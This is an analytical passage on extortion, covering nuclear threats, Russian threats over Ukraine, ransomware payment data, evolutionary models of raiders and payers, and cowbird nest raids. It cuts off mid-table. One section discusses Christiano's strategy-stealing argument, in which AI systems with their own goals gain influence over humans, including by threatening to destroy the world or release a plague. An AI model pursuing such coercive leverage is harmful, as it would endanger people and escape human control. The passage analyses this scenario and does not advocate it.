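All of these studies start from explicit threats, so they may miss the most effective leverage, which makes people comply before they are threatened. Suppose that six towns in ten would pay a raider if he came. Five of the six are frightened enough to send him grain every autumn before he asks, so he threatens only the other five towns, and one of them pays. A historian who counted his threats would report a success rate of 20 percent and might conclude that he had little power.

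The same could be true of nuclear states. A weak country may drop a policy without any crisis because it fears a powerful neighbor's arsenal. Sechser and Fuhrmann's model of who makes threats corrects for some differences between the disputes that produce threats and those that don't, but it can't account for concessions that nobody recorded.

Downes and Glaser doubt that these hidden successes are common. Few states would use nuclear weapons over a minor issue, so a target would have reason to concede in advance only on something important, and historians would notice such a concession. The target would also do better to wait, because the threat might never come, and if it did, the target could usually still concede. The strongest candidate they discuss is the American recognition of the People's Republic of China after China built a bomb. But the United States wanted to isolate the Soviet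 Union, which could explain the decision without any nuclear pressure.

Their reasoning is more convincing for single dramatic concessions than for habits of caution, because a government that avoids provoking its neighbor in many small ways leaves historians much less evidence.

The success rate can also be biased upward. If threateners leave determined targets alone, most recorded threats will be against targets likely to yield. There is little evidence in the data that nuclear states do badly because they take on harder issues. According to Sechser and Fuhrmann, 51 percent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent of other challengers' demands.

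### Russian threats over Ukraine

Since these data end, Russia has made many nuclear threats during its war against Ukraine. Perkovich reports a count of 135 between February 2022 and December 2024. Most are deterrent threats, meant to keep Western governments from intervening or from sending Ukraine more and better weapons. Deterring those governments should be easier than making them give something up.

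Russia's nuclear threats seem to have slowed military aid to Ukraine without stopping it, as Blank (2025) concludes in *Vladimir Putin’s endless nuclear threats are a sign of Russian weakness*. According to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia only intimidates with nuclear weapons*, many countries kept supporting Ukraine but set "red lines" for themselves that Russia could exploit.

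The effect of Russia's nuclear threats appears to have faded. *Russia's Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026), from the Estonian research center ICDS, finds that fear of escalation arguably affected early debates about air defenses and long-range weapons, but that governments later treated steps they had once considered dangerous as routine. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (Desyatnikov, 2026) argues that the threats constrained aid under President Biden but had backfired by late October 2025.

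The threats may have worked early on partly because the harm from giving in to them fell on someone else. Idarand (2025) says in *For as Long as It Works* that Ukraine suffers for Western caution. A government that held back a shipment of missiles lost little itself, so even a slight risk of nuclear war could seem reason enough to wait.

We would expect the later decline when a threatener leaves refusals unpunished. Suppose a town thinks a raider is equally likely to be one who burns the wheat after one refusal in four or one who never burns it. The chance of a fire after a refusal is then one in eight, and the town would pay up to 10. If it sees five refusals go unpunished, it should lower the chance to about one in twenty, and it would then pay less than 4. RealClearDefense (2026) notes that American officials observed no change in Russia's nuclear posture after its threats, which gave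 Western governments a further reason to discount them.

Even so, not every threat is a bluff. According to the online article *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*, Perkovich graded all the Russian threats of the war and found only one urgent threat, in September and October 2022, when Russian forces were losing ground. A town that has learned to ignore a raider's routine threats could misjudge a threat he makes when he is desperate.

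The evidence is weaker than the agreement among these writers suggests. Western governments also had to consider their own stocks, the time needed to train Ukrainians and opposition at home, so nobody can say exactly how much aid the threats held back. Several of the writers also want the West to do more for Ukraine, which gives them a reason to blame past delays on fear and to describe present threats as hollow.

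### What ransomware earns

Ransomware is closer to the raider's business because the gangs have many targets, ask for money and can return to the same victims. But most of the figures come from companies that sell to victims or investigators.

Chainalysis, which sells cryptocurrency tracing data and tools, estimates total ransomware payments. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives the Chainalysis estimate for 2025 as $820 million, 8 percent less than the $892 million for 2024. These estimates tend to be revised upward. The first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, and Chainalysis says the 2025 figure may eventually pass $900 million. Marrinan (2026) explains in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* that tracing firms generally count only what they can prove, so the true totals are probably higher.

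The number of attacks that the gangs claimed rose by half in 2025, according to Bashir's (2026) report on the same Chainalysis study. If both sets of figures are roughly right, the average income per claimed attack fell by almost two fifths. Gangs have an interest in exaggerating the number of their victims, so income per actual attack may have fallen by less.

Estimates of the share of victims who pay vary widely, largely because they cover different victims.

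| Compiler | Victims covered | Period | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Ransomware victims in general | 2025 | 28% |
| Coveware | Its clients | Third quarter of 2025 | 23% |
| Coveware | Its clients who suffered only data theft | Second quarter of 2026 | 15% |
| Sophos | Surveyed organizations whose data was encrypted | The year before early 2026 | 48% |

Coveware helps victims respond to attacks, and its professional advice may make its clients less likely to pay than other victims. It belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software and benefits if customers believe that backups make payment unnecessary. Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore* quotes Coveware figures showing that victims paid in about 85 percent of attacks in 2019. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* gives Coveware's figure for the payment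 rate in the third quarter of 2025, and Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a new record low in the second quarter of 2026.

Sophos commissioned a survey for *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) of 2,158 people at organizations in 17 countries that had been attacked in the past year. The company sells security software and has an interest in showing that attacks are common and costly. Attackers encrypted data in 56 percent of cases, and 48 percent of those victims paid. That rate is higher than the Chainalysis figure mainly because it leaves out attacks that failed to encrypt anything. If none of the other victims paid, the rate for all the organizations attacked was about 27 percent, which is close to the Chainalysis figure.

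The companies disagree just as much about the size of payments. The median payment was nearly $60,000 in Chainalysis's data for 2025, $150,000 among Coveware's clients in the second quarter of 2026 and $769,000 in Sophos's survey. Sophos surveyed only organizations with at least 100 employees, while a tracing firm like Chainalysis also sees payments by very small ones.

Victims seem less likely to resist smaller demands. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes gangs that attack many medium-sized companies at low cost, ask for less and get paid more often than average. This is the trade-off between D and y that limits how much the raider can demand.

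### Refusal, backups and payment bans

A backup reduces H, because a victim that can restore its files does not need the gang's key. In Sophos's survey, 66 percent of organizations with encrypted data recovered it from backups, up from 54 percent a year earlier. Yet the share that paid stayed close to its four-year average. Some victims evidently used a backup and also paid, perhaps because the backup was incomplete or the gang had also stolen data. Backups also leave much of the harm in place, since recovery still cost an average of $1.7 million.

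Victims of data theft pay less often than other victims, even though backups don't help when a gang threatens to publish stolen files. This is probably because they have learned how little the payment buys. A victim can test a decryption key but can't check that a criminal has deleted every copy of a file. When police broke up the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found data that it had promised to delete. Coveware describes a similar case from June 2026, in which someone apparently paid a gang to delete data taken from customers of the software company Klue, but a separate criminal group turned out to have samples of it. A victim that expects this, like a town that expects the raider to burn the field anyway, has little reason to pay.

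Some victims still pay very large sums. In the second quarter of 2026, the average ransom payment among Coveware's clients rose by 176 percent to about $1.9 million, although the median fell by half. A few large payments caused most of the rise, especially those by law firms after a gang stole their clients' confidential records. Publication could ruin these firms, so it was worth paying for a promise not to publish, even an uncertain one.

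Governments have tried to make refusal compulsory. North Carolina and Florida, for example, forbid state agencies and local governments to pay ransoms. Such laws could change behavior, since 72 percent of the state and local governments in Sophos's survey whose data was encrypted paid, compared with 32 percent of retailers. It is unclear whether the laws have reduced attacks. Like a town's policy of never paying, a ban deters only a gang that expects the victim to obey it. If a gang attacks anyway, the ban removes what may be the victim's least costly option.

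A ban on ransom payments also has to stop nearly all of them. Suppose that refusal costs the gang nothing, a threat costs it 1 and the demand is 15. The gang breaks even when one victim in fifteen pays. A ban that one victim in ten secretly evades would cut its income sharply but leave it with a small profit.

### Comparing the terms

The threatener's average gain is yD − (1 − y)pK − m. The records of nuclear threats and ransomware differ much more in some of these terms than in others.

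| Term | Nuclear threats | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| y, the share that yields | About 20 to 30% | About 15 to 48% |
| D, the demand | Territory, troop withdrawals, changes of policy | Money, most often tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| p, the chance of execution | Usually very low | High |
| K, the cost of execution | Sanctions, isolation and new enemies, even without retaliation | Almost nothing |
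| m, the cost of the threat | A public crisis, usually with a show of force | Low for gangs that attack many victims, higher for carefully chosen ones |

Ransomware is a business and nuclear blackmail is not mainly because K differs between them, and K also determines much of p. The share that yields does not explain the difference, since the ranges for the two overlap. A gang that has locked a victim's files carries out its threat by doing nothing, so the victim has little reason to think it is bluffing. A nuclear state, as its target knows, would have to take a step that might hurt it more than winning the demand would help.

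The raider's gain depends heavily on K, his cost of carrying out a threat. If only 20 percent of towns pay, he still gains 1 per threat when burning the wheat costs him 5, as in the base case, but he loses 18 when it costs him 100. To break even at the higher cost, he would have to keep p, the chance that he carries out a refused threat, at or below one in forty. But a town that knew this would pay at most 2 to avoid harm of 80, and he is asking for 15. The harm would have to be above 600 to support that demand. Nuclear weapons can do harm on that scale, which is why nuclear threats sometimes work, but a threatener who needs to keep p so low is always close to being ignored.

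The number of targets widens the gap. A gang loses little when one target refuses, and it can try another. All the nuclear powers together made about fifty compellent threats of any kind in more than half a century, and each risked a war or public humiliation. About three quarters involved a show of force, so even m was high.

The base case assumes that 60 percent of towns pay, which these figures suggest is too high. If 28 percent paid, the share Chainalysis reports for ransomware, the raider would gain 2.3 per threat instead of 7.5. He could make up the difference by threatening about three times as many towns.

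## Working out whether threat-making spreads

A raider who profits from threats has reason to keep making them. Threat-making spreads only if raiders also do better than people who never threaten anyone, and continue to do so as raiding changes the towns. A simple model can show when this happens, though its numbers are invented and it leaves out targets that strike back.

### When threatening beats farming alone

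In a hypothetical large population of communities, each has holdings of 100. *Peaceable* communities only farm, while *threateners* farm and, once a season, each threaten another community chosen at random. Communities that do better grow faster or attract more imitators, so their disposition becomes more common.

If threateners are as likely as anyone else to receive threats, and respond to them in the same way, the two kinds differ only in what their own threats earn. Threateners therefore gain on the peaceable when yD − (1 − y)pK − m is above zero, which means that

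y > (pK + m)/(D + pK).

In the base case this is 2.25/16.25, so threatening spreads if more than 14 percent of targets yield. If threateners carried out every refused threat, the break-even share would rise to 30 percent. If 28 percent of towns paid, the share Chainalysis reports for ransomware, a raider who burned the wheat after every refusal would lose 0.4 per threat, unless more towns paid because he always followed through.

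Threat-making can spread slowly. If 60 percent of targets yield and communities grow in proportion to their holdings, threateners who start as 1 percent of the population take about 64 seasons to become half of it. If only 28 percent yield, they take about 200 seasons. Conditions would have to stay much the same throughout.

Threatening may also take time away from farming. If each ride reduces the raiders' harvest by 5, m rises from 1 to 6 and the break-even share rises from 14 to 45 percent. Threats are therefore less likely to spread where people can earn a good living in other ways.

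Threateners also limit each other's success. If they refuse all demands while six in ten peaceable communities yield, they meet more refusals and suffer more fires as they become more common. They stop gaining on the peaceable at about 59 percent of the population, so under these assumptions they become a majority but don't replace everyone else.

### Why paying spreads among the targets

The mix of targets also changes. Yielders lose 15 per threat, and resisters lose 20 on average. Yielders therefore do better whenever D is below pH, which is also when yielding makes sense for a town that considers only the current harvest. If every community receives one threat a season, the ratio of yielders to resisters doubles in about 11 seasons.

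Paying is bad for the targets as a group. If fewer than 14 percent of them paid, threatening would lose money and die out, and no town would have to pay or lose any wheat. But a town that refuses bears the risk of fire alone, while every town benefits from the raiders' lower income. Selection acts on each town's own losses, so it favors paying, and the more towns pay, the faster threatening spreads.

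The outcome therefore depends on the population's starting mix. If nearly all towns refuse at first, the raiders may give up before paying spreads. If many towns pay, payments lead to more threats, and threats lead to more payments.

### What happens when threats are rare

Success weakens a population of resisters because, once the raiders have gone, a town that would pay does just as well as one that would refuse. If threats reach each town only once in a hundred seasons, yielders still have an advantage, but they need about 1,400 seasons to double relative to resisters. Over that time, other influences are likely to matter more. Newcomers arrive with different habits, children don't learn why their grandparents refused, and some towns change for no particular reason. Biologists call such undirected change *drift*.

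In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) studied drift in the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but in experiments people often refuse low offers.

Gale and colleagues model proposers and responders as two large populations. Strategies spread when they earn more than average, but a small share of players in each population mistakenly learn behavior suited to some other game. In simulations of dividing 40 units, the usual offer settled at 9 units, a little over a fifth, when responders made more of these mistakes than proposers did. It fell to 1 unit when proposers made far more mistakes than responders. The figure of a fifth depends on the details of the model, and Gale and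 colleagues ask readers not to remember the paper for it.

Once proposers have learned not to make low offers, responders who would refuse such offers rarely have to. These responders therefore lose little, and selection against them is weak. Mistakes then keep enough of them in the population to make low offers unprofitable.

A smaller version of the game has the same structure as Selten's chain-store game. The proposer can make a high offer, which gives both players 2, or a low one, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts it. A low offer is better for the proposer only if more than two thirds of responders would accept it. Mistakes push the responders toward an even mix of accepting and refusing, which is enough to discourage low offers. For this to last when mistakes are rare, the responders have to be about 5.8 times as error-prone as the proposers. That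 difference is plausible, because people are probably less attentive to choices that hardly affect them.

In the base case, however, drift toward an even mix would help the raiders. They need only 14 percent of towns to yield, so they would return long before half the towns did. Gale and colleagues describe the same reversal in their game. If an accepted low offer gave the proposer 5 instead of 3, an even mix of responders would no longer discourage low offers, and the habit of refusing would disappear no matter how error-prone the responders were.

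The cost of carrying out a threat therefore affects how many towns must refuse to keep raiders away, as well as the raider's income. With K at 100 instead of 5, threats would pay only if 65 percent of towns yielded, almost the same as in the small ultimatum game. An even mix of yielding and refusing towns would then keep raiders away. If threats were cheap to carry out, as they are for ransomware gangs, more than 86 percent of the population would have to refuse. Drift would maintain such a population only if it strongly favored refusing, which might happen if newcomers came from places where people refuse as a matter of honor.

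### When threateners can recognize resisters

So far the raiders have chosen their targets blindly, but a raider who knows that a town will refuse has little reason to visit it. Let r be the probability that a threatener recognizes a resister and leaves it alone. For every 15 that a yielder loses, a resister now loses an average of (1 − r)pH, so resisting wins when

(1 − r)pH < D.

Resisters grow faster than yielders if threateners avoid them often enough. This requires r to be above 0.25 in the base case, and above 0.81 if a fire is certain after a refusal. These are the same figures as for the town that adopts a fixed policy of never paying, but here the towns needn't choose anything.

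A smaller demand makes it harder for resisters to win, because yielders then lose less.

| Demand | Chance of fire after a refusal | Share of yielders above which threatening pays | Chance of recognition above which refusing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

A raider who demands 8 needs more towns to pay than one who demands 15, but he also drives fewer payers out of the population. Raiders as a group might do best in the long run by demanding little. Each is still tempted to demand more, because the others share the loss when payers become scarce.

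Threateners also benefit from recognizing resisters. If they spot half of the resisters before setting out, they waste fewer rides and burn fewer fields for nothing, so threatening is profitable as long as more than about 7 percent of towns yield. If they could spot every resister, it would be profitable even if only one town yielded.

Threat-making probably comes in repeated outbreaks. At r = 0.5, resisters lose 10 for every 15 that yielders lose, so yielders decline until the raiders give up. Selection then favors neither kind of town, drift brings some yielders back, and the raiders return once there are enough yielders.

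Raiders recognize resisters by signs such as banners, which yielders can copy. A yielder that does so gets the same protection without risking a fire. If many do this, raiders learn to ignore the banners, r falls, and genuine resisters lose their advantage. A record of refusing threats is harder to fake, but a town can acquire one only by risking a fire.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

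Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025) note in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* that most game-theory research on extortion is not about threats of destruction. That research grew out of a discovery about the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can base its choice on earlier rounds.

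In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012), William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can fix the relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the other does. An *extortion strategy* uses this to claim a fixed multiple of the other player's gains. For example, a player can ensure that its average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as its opponent's does. It needs to remember only the previous round:

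- After both cooperated, it cooperates with a probability of 11/13.
- After it cooperated and the opponent defected, it cooperates with a probability of 1/2.
- After it defected and the opponent cooperated, it cooperates with a probability of 7/26.
- After both defected, it defects.

Against the extortioner, an opponent that always defects gets 1 per round. If it always cooperates, it gets about 1.91 and the extortioner gets about 3.73. No other strategy earns the opponent more, so if it adjusts its play only to raise its own score, it ends up cooperating every time and getting the smaller share.

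When two extortioners meet, each insists on gaining three times as much as the other, which is possible for both only if neither gains anything. They end up defecting permanently and get 1 each, while two steady cooperators get 3 each. As extortioners spread through a single population, they meet each other more often and lose their advantage.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013) found in *Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that in fairly large populations, extortion helps cooperation evolve by displacing constant defectors, but doesn't last. It lasts in very small populations, and does particularly well when two separate populations play against each other, as hosts and parasites do, so that extortioners in the same population never meet. The population that evolves more slowly has the advantage, because the faster one adapts to extortion by cooperating.

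If raiders threaten only towns and never other raiders, they too form a separate population, and the limit of 59 percent no longer applies. Raiders can also gain share when there are few communities. Suppose that every target refuses, and that the raider loses 2.25 and the target 20 on average from each threat. The raider gets poorer, but if there are fewer than ten equal communities, his share of the total still rises because his victim loses so much more. A peaceable bystander's share rises even more. With ten or more communities, the victim's loss changes the total too little to offset the raider's own loss, and his share falls.

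But the extortioner in the prisoner's dilemma punishes an opponent by defecting, which earns more in that round than cooperating would, so the equivalent of the raider's K is below zero instead of 5. Theextortioner's opponent can also secure 1 per round by defecting, so it loses only the benefit of cooperation by refusing, while the town loses most of what it had. The extortion strategy is therefore closer to a hard bargain over shared gains than to a threat of destruction, and its failure in large populations is little reason to expect threats of destruction to fail there.

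Ramírez and colleagues study a third kind of extortion, in which the extortioner demands a fee from one player and threatens, if refused, to pay that player's rival for making a damaging move. Like the raider's threat, this one works only if it is binding.

### Birds that wreck nests

Some birds may practice extortion without understanding it. *Brood parasites*, such as cuckoos and cowbirds, lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. Many hosts accept eggs that look nothing like their own. In 1979 the biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested that a parasite might enforce this by destroying the nests of hosts that threw out the parasite's egg, an idea now called the *mafia hypothesis*. The demand is then that the host raise the parasite's chick, and the harm is the loss of the host's whole brood.

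*Magpie Host Manipulation by Great Spotted Cuckoos* (Soler et al., 1995) tested the idea in Spain. The researchers removed cuckoo eggs from some magpie nests and left them in others. Predators attacked the nests without cuckoo eggs more often. According to the National Wildlife Federation's *Bullies of the Bird World*, Manuel Soler was surprised that most of the experimental nests had been raided, because his team had never seen cuckoos behave as predators. Researchers who looked for similar behavior among great spotted cuckoos in Israel and common cuckoos in Japan didn't find it.

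It is hard to tell from such a comparison who did the raiding. In *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance of parasitic eggs*, Hoover and Robinson (2007) tried to rule out predators other than cowbirds. They studied prothonotary warblers, which accept the eggs of brown-headed cowbirds, in the swamp forests of southern Illinois. The warblers nested in boxes on greased poles that kept other predators off, and the researchers could shut cowbirds out by narrowing the entrance. They divided 182 nests into five groups.

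| Treatment | Nests | Share raided |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers removed the cowbird egg, and cowbirds could return | 46 | 56% |
| No cowbird had laid in the nest, but cowbirds could enter | 72 | 20% |
| The cowbird egg stayed, and cowbirds could return | 32 | 6% |
| Researchers removed the cowbird egg and then shut cowbirds out | 16 | 0% |
| Cowbirds could never enter | 16 | 0% |

Nests that lost a cowbird egg were not raided if cowbirds couldn't get back in, which strongly suggests that cowbirds did the raiding. Two findings count against another explanation Hoover and Robinson considered, that the warblers destroyed and deserted their own clutches after losing an egg. Clutches were about the same size in the two groups that lost a cowbird egg, and raids occurred only where cowbirds had access. Another 17 nests, built after the cowbirds had stopped laying, were not raided even though cowbirds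 could enter them.

The warblers did better by accepting the cowbird egg. Nests produced 60 percent fewer young warblers when the researchers removed the egg than when they left it. In the model's terms, D was below pH, and the parasites mostly spared the hosts that accepted the egg. The experiment covered only one nesting attempt per pair, so it doesn't measure how refusing affects the number of young a pair raises over a season or a lifetime.

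Raids on nests without a cowbird egg need a separate explanation. A cowbird that finds a nest too late to lay in it can destroy the clutch, wait for the hosts to start again and lay in the new nest. Biologists call this *farming*. Cowbirds laid in 85 percent of the 20 replacement nests that Hoover and Robinson could follow, compared with 36 percent of other nests from the same period. A raid can therefore benefit the cowbird directly, whereas a fire does not directly benefit the raider who sets it.

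Hoover and Robinson attribute the difference between 20 and 56 percent to retaliation. Farming might also explain some of it. Cowbirds had found every nest from which the researchers removed an egg, but they may never have found some of the nests they hadn't laid in. If cowbirds destroyed any nest they knew of that lacked a cowbird egg, they could produce the same pattern without retaliating. This would make no difference to the hosts, since throwing out the egg would still expose them to a raid.

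Other cowbirds seem not to punish hosts for rejecting their eggs. Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022), in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, examined records of dark-eyed juncos in Virginia. Researchers had removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests and left them in 46. Juncos were more likely to raise young in the nests without the cowbird eggs, the opposite of what the mafia hypothesis predicts. The researchers had removed eggs when they happened to find them, not as part of a designed experiment, so the two sets of nests may have differed in other ways.

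These juncos also had little reason to accept cowbird eggs, since only 5 of the 46 nests that kept one produced any young juncos. A threat can't make acceptance worthwhile when accepting the egg does nearly as much harm as a raid. Turner and colleagues add that cowbirds reached the area only in the 1960s, and that retaliation may be a habit of cowbirds in certain places or even of a few individual birds. They found signs of cowbird attacks in six nests, but some of these nests had never lost a cowbird egg.

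### Why a parasite would retaliate

Critics of the mafia hypothesis asked how retaliation could evolve, since wrecking a nest doesn't bring back the egg the host threw out. Maria Abou Chakra and colleagues answered in *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* (2014), using an evolutionary model in which hosts can learn. A host that loses its nest after rejecting an egg may accept the next one, which benefits the parasite's later chicks. This requires hosts that can learn and parasites that return to the same nests, according to the Max Planck Society's *Fear of the cuckoo mafia*.

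Retaliating parasites rise and fall in number in this model but don't take over permanently. *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance of avian brood parasites* (2016) describes similar cycles in earlier models, where retaliation evolves when many hosts reject eggs. Its own model includes farming, and neither side wins permanently there either, according to *Host birds only tolerate parasitic cuckoo eggs in their nests when they fear retaliation* (2016).

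This is compatible with the model of the towns, in which threats spread when many targets yield, because the two models concern different dispositions. Every parasite makes the demand by laying an egg, but parasites differ in whether they punish a refusal. If all hosts accept the egg, a parasite that would retaliate does no better than one that wouldn't.

The same problem could undermine the raiders, because p is also a disposition and need not stay at 0.25. In the base case, a raider who always bluffs saves an average of 0.5 per threat in burning costs, and towns pay him as often as the others because they can't tell him apart. Bluffers should therefore spread. Once they make up more than a quarter of the raiders, the average chance of a fire falls below 0.19 and towns do better by refusing a demand of 15. If raiders are anonymous and never return, a raider who carries out his threat bears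 the cost of burning while all the others share the benefit. Burning is worthwhile only if the raider who burns gets the benefit himself, for example because he returns to the same towns and they remember him.

### Keeping a share without making threats

Peaceable communities might hope to keep their share of the world by copying everything useful that threateners do except the threats. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano examined a similar hope about artificial intelligence. He imagined that humans control 99 percent of the world's resources and AI systems with their own goals control the other 1 percent. If humans split into 99 groups that could each gain influence as effectively as the AI systems, symmetry suggests that each group would end up with as much influence as the AI systems, so humans would have 99 percent of the total.

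The argument rests on the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Under this assumption, for any strategy that such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of influence, which they can later use as they like. This is plausible for earning money or gathering resources, because an AI system that shares human goals can do the same things and keep the proceeds for humans.

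Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, several of which involve threats. In his clearest example, 99 percent of agents hold one set of values and 1 percent another. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets an even split, and the majority can't copy this strategy because of the difference between H and K. If the minority carried out its threat, it would lose 1 and the majority would lose 99. If the majority made the same threat, the figures would be reversed. The majority would lose 49 by accepting an even split, so its critical risk is 49/99, and it should give in if it thinks the chance that the minority means it is more than about half. Christiano has no strong view on how serious this problem is but can imagine that it matters a great deal.

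He also points out that humans may be easier to threaten because they need food, air and a livable environment. An AI system that cared about none of these could threaten to release a plague or ruin ecosystems. But he notes that machines depend on complex infrastructure, so humans could have the advantage instead. Agents that don't care whether the world survives can make commitments that others would find too dangerous. Agents with strong scruples about how they acquire resources may fall behind those without any, unless the majority can agree to suppress the unscrupulous.

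Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to reason from while looking for ways it might fail. Where destruction takes few resources, threats deserve more weight than the other possible failures on his list, because someone with very little of the world's wealth can make them. The towns can copy a raider's plows, horses and walls, but they can copy his income from threats only by becoming raiders themselves.

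Peaceable communities may not need to take up threat-making themselves if they all refuse to give in to threats. When threateners hold 1 percent of all wealth and every target resists, a threatener loses 2.25 on each threat, while the average peaceable community loses only about 0.2 a season, so the threateners' share of wealth shrinks. But if threateners hold more than about a tenth of all wealth and keep making threats despite the refusals, peaceable communities lose a larger fraction of their wealth than the threateners do. The threateners' share then grows, even though each of them would be richer if it stopped.

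Christiano adds that a majority doesn't have to copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. A majority safe behind its walls has plenty of time to stop a would-be conqueror, but it can save the wheat from a raider only if it reaches him before he burns it.

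## Judging whether defensive retaliation keeps extortion worthwhile

A town that can't stop a raider from burning its wheat can still threaten to burn his barns afterwards. Snyder called this deterrence by punishment. It requires the same things as extortion: horsemen, torches and people willing to take losses to do harm that gains them nothing directly. A region might therefore be protected from raiders only if it fills with towns that can raid. Whether this ends extortion depends on how much each side loses from retaliation and on whether the towns use their horsemen only to retaliate.

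### What retaliation costs a raider

Suppose that towns strike back half the time when a raider burns their wheat, and each strike does him 80 units of harm. He then loses an average of 45 units for each field he burns, instead of 5. Threats are worthwhile only if more than 47 percent of towns give in, compared with 14 percent when nobody strikes back.

Retaliation cuts the raider's average gain from 7.5 to 3.5 in the base case, where 60 percent of towns yield, so extortion is still worthwhile. If only 28 percent yield, retaliation turns a gain of 2.3 into a loss of 4.9. If every burned town struck back, the share of towns that must yield for the raider to break even would rise to 61 percent, so he would lose slightly in the base case.

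Retaliation also makes a raider's threats less believable, because if he expects to lose 45 by burning a field, he has more reason to leave without burning it. If he carried out 15 percent of refused threats instead of 25 percent, the most a town would pay would fall from 20 to 12, so it would refuse his demand of 15.

Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* uses a game that shows how this could keep the raider from coming at all. A challenger decides whether to make a demand, a defender decides whether to concede or resist, and if the defender resists, the challenger decides whether to back down or fight. If both would rather give way than fight, the defender can safely resist because the challenger will back down, and the challenger, foreseeing this, makes no demand. But if the challenger would rather fight than back down, the defender concedes, so the demand is worth making. The town's readiness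 to strike back can turn the second case into the first by making the raider prefer riding home to fighting.

The raider must also have something to lose. Zagare calls a threat *capable* if carrying it out would leave the challenger worse off than if he had left things alone, and deterrence in these models always fails without a capable threat. For example, a town cannot deter a raider by threatening to burn his barns if he lives in a tent and moves every week.

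*Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions another option, punishing the threat itself without waiting for a fire. If half the refusing towns did this, the raider would risk retaliation after every refusal instead of after one in four, and threats would pay only if more than 75 percent of towns yielded. But the towns would have to strike much more often, sometimes at raiders who were bluffing. A raider who has just lost his barns may also be more likely to burn the wheat.

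### Who pays for revenge

A town that strikes back loses 5 and doesn't recover its wheat, so its threat to retaliate has the same credibility problem as the raider's threat. Zagare finds a similar problem in earlier theories of nuclear deterrence, which had to assume that a state was rational when others deterred it but irrational when it threatened mutual destruction.

A town that always strikes back loses 21.25 per threat on average, a town that only refuses loses 20, and a town that pays loses 15. If raiders can't tell the towns apart and threaten each of them once a season, the ratio of towns that only refuse to towns that always strike back doubles in about 44 seasons. The ratio of towns that pay to towns that always strike back doubles in about 9 seasons.

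Retaliators do worse partly because most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose that burning a raider's barns averts one later threat, which could have been aimed at any of twenty towns. This saves the region at least 15, but the town that struck back lost 5 by doing so and can expect to save at most 1 for itself. Retaliation makes more sense for a town that expects the same raider to return. If it would lose 20 to his next threat, striking back is worthwhile when the chance of averting that threat is above one quarter.

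*Factors of extortion scenarios* treats measures against extortion as a public good. Most agents gain when extortion becomes harder, at least while they don't know whether they will make or receive threats. But each is tempted to leave the work to others. The most vulnerable agents gain the most, so they are likely to contribute the most.

Success weakens retaliators, as it does plain resisters. Retaliators face stronger pressure to disarm, because a town that disbands its horsemen once the raiders stop coming also no longer has to feed them.

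### Retaliation in animal contests

Biologists also wanted to know how retaliation could protect a population if each individual risked harm by retaliating. In many snake species, males wrestle each other without using their fangs. Mule deer push furiously against each other's antlers but don't attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. The usual explanation was that deadly fights would harm the species, but selection acts mainly on individuals, and a snake that bit its rivals would seem to have an advantage.

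In 1970 the American scientist George Price submitted a paper arguing that retaliation gave individual animals an advantage. *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2005) reports that the British biologist John Maynard Smith saw the paper's merits but thought it far too long for *Nature*. Maynard Smith later worked out the mathematics himself, found that Price had never published the idea, and wrote a paper with him.

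Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, simulated contests between animals that take turns to fight conventionally, fight dangerously or retreat. Each dangerous move has a 10 percent chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then retreats. Winning is worth 60, a serious injury costs 100 and a scratch costs 2. Animals that avoid serious injury also get up to 20 for the time and energy they save when a contest is short. The animals follow five strategies:

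- *Mouse* never fights dangerously and retreats at once if its opponent does.
- *Hawk* always fights dangerously until it suffers a serious injury or its opponent retreats.
- *Bully* fights dangerously if it moves first or if its opponent fights conventionally. It fights conventionally when its opponent hits back, and retreats if that happens a second time.
- *Retaliator* fights conventionally but answers a dangerous move with another.
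- *Prober-Retaliator* behaves like Retaliator, except that it occasionally tries a dangerous move and continues if its opponent doesn't hit back.

The computer ran 2,000 contests for each pairing. The table gives the average payoff to each column's strategy against each row's opponent.

| Opponent | Mouse earns | Hawk earns | Bully earns | Retaliator earns | Prober-Retaliator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
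| Mouse | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| Hawk | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| Bully | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
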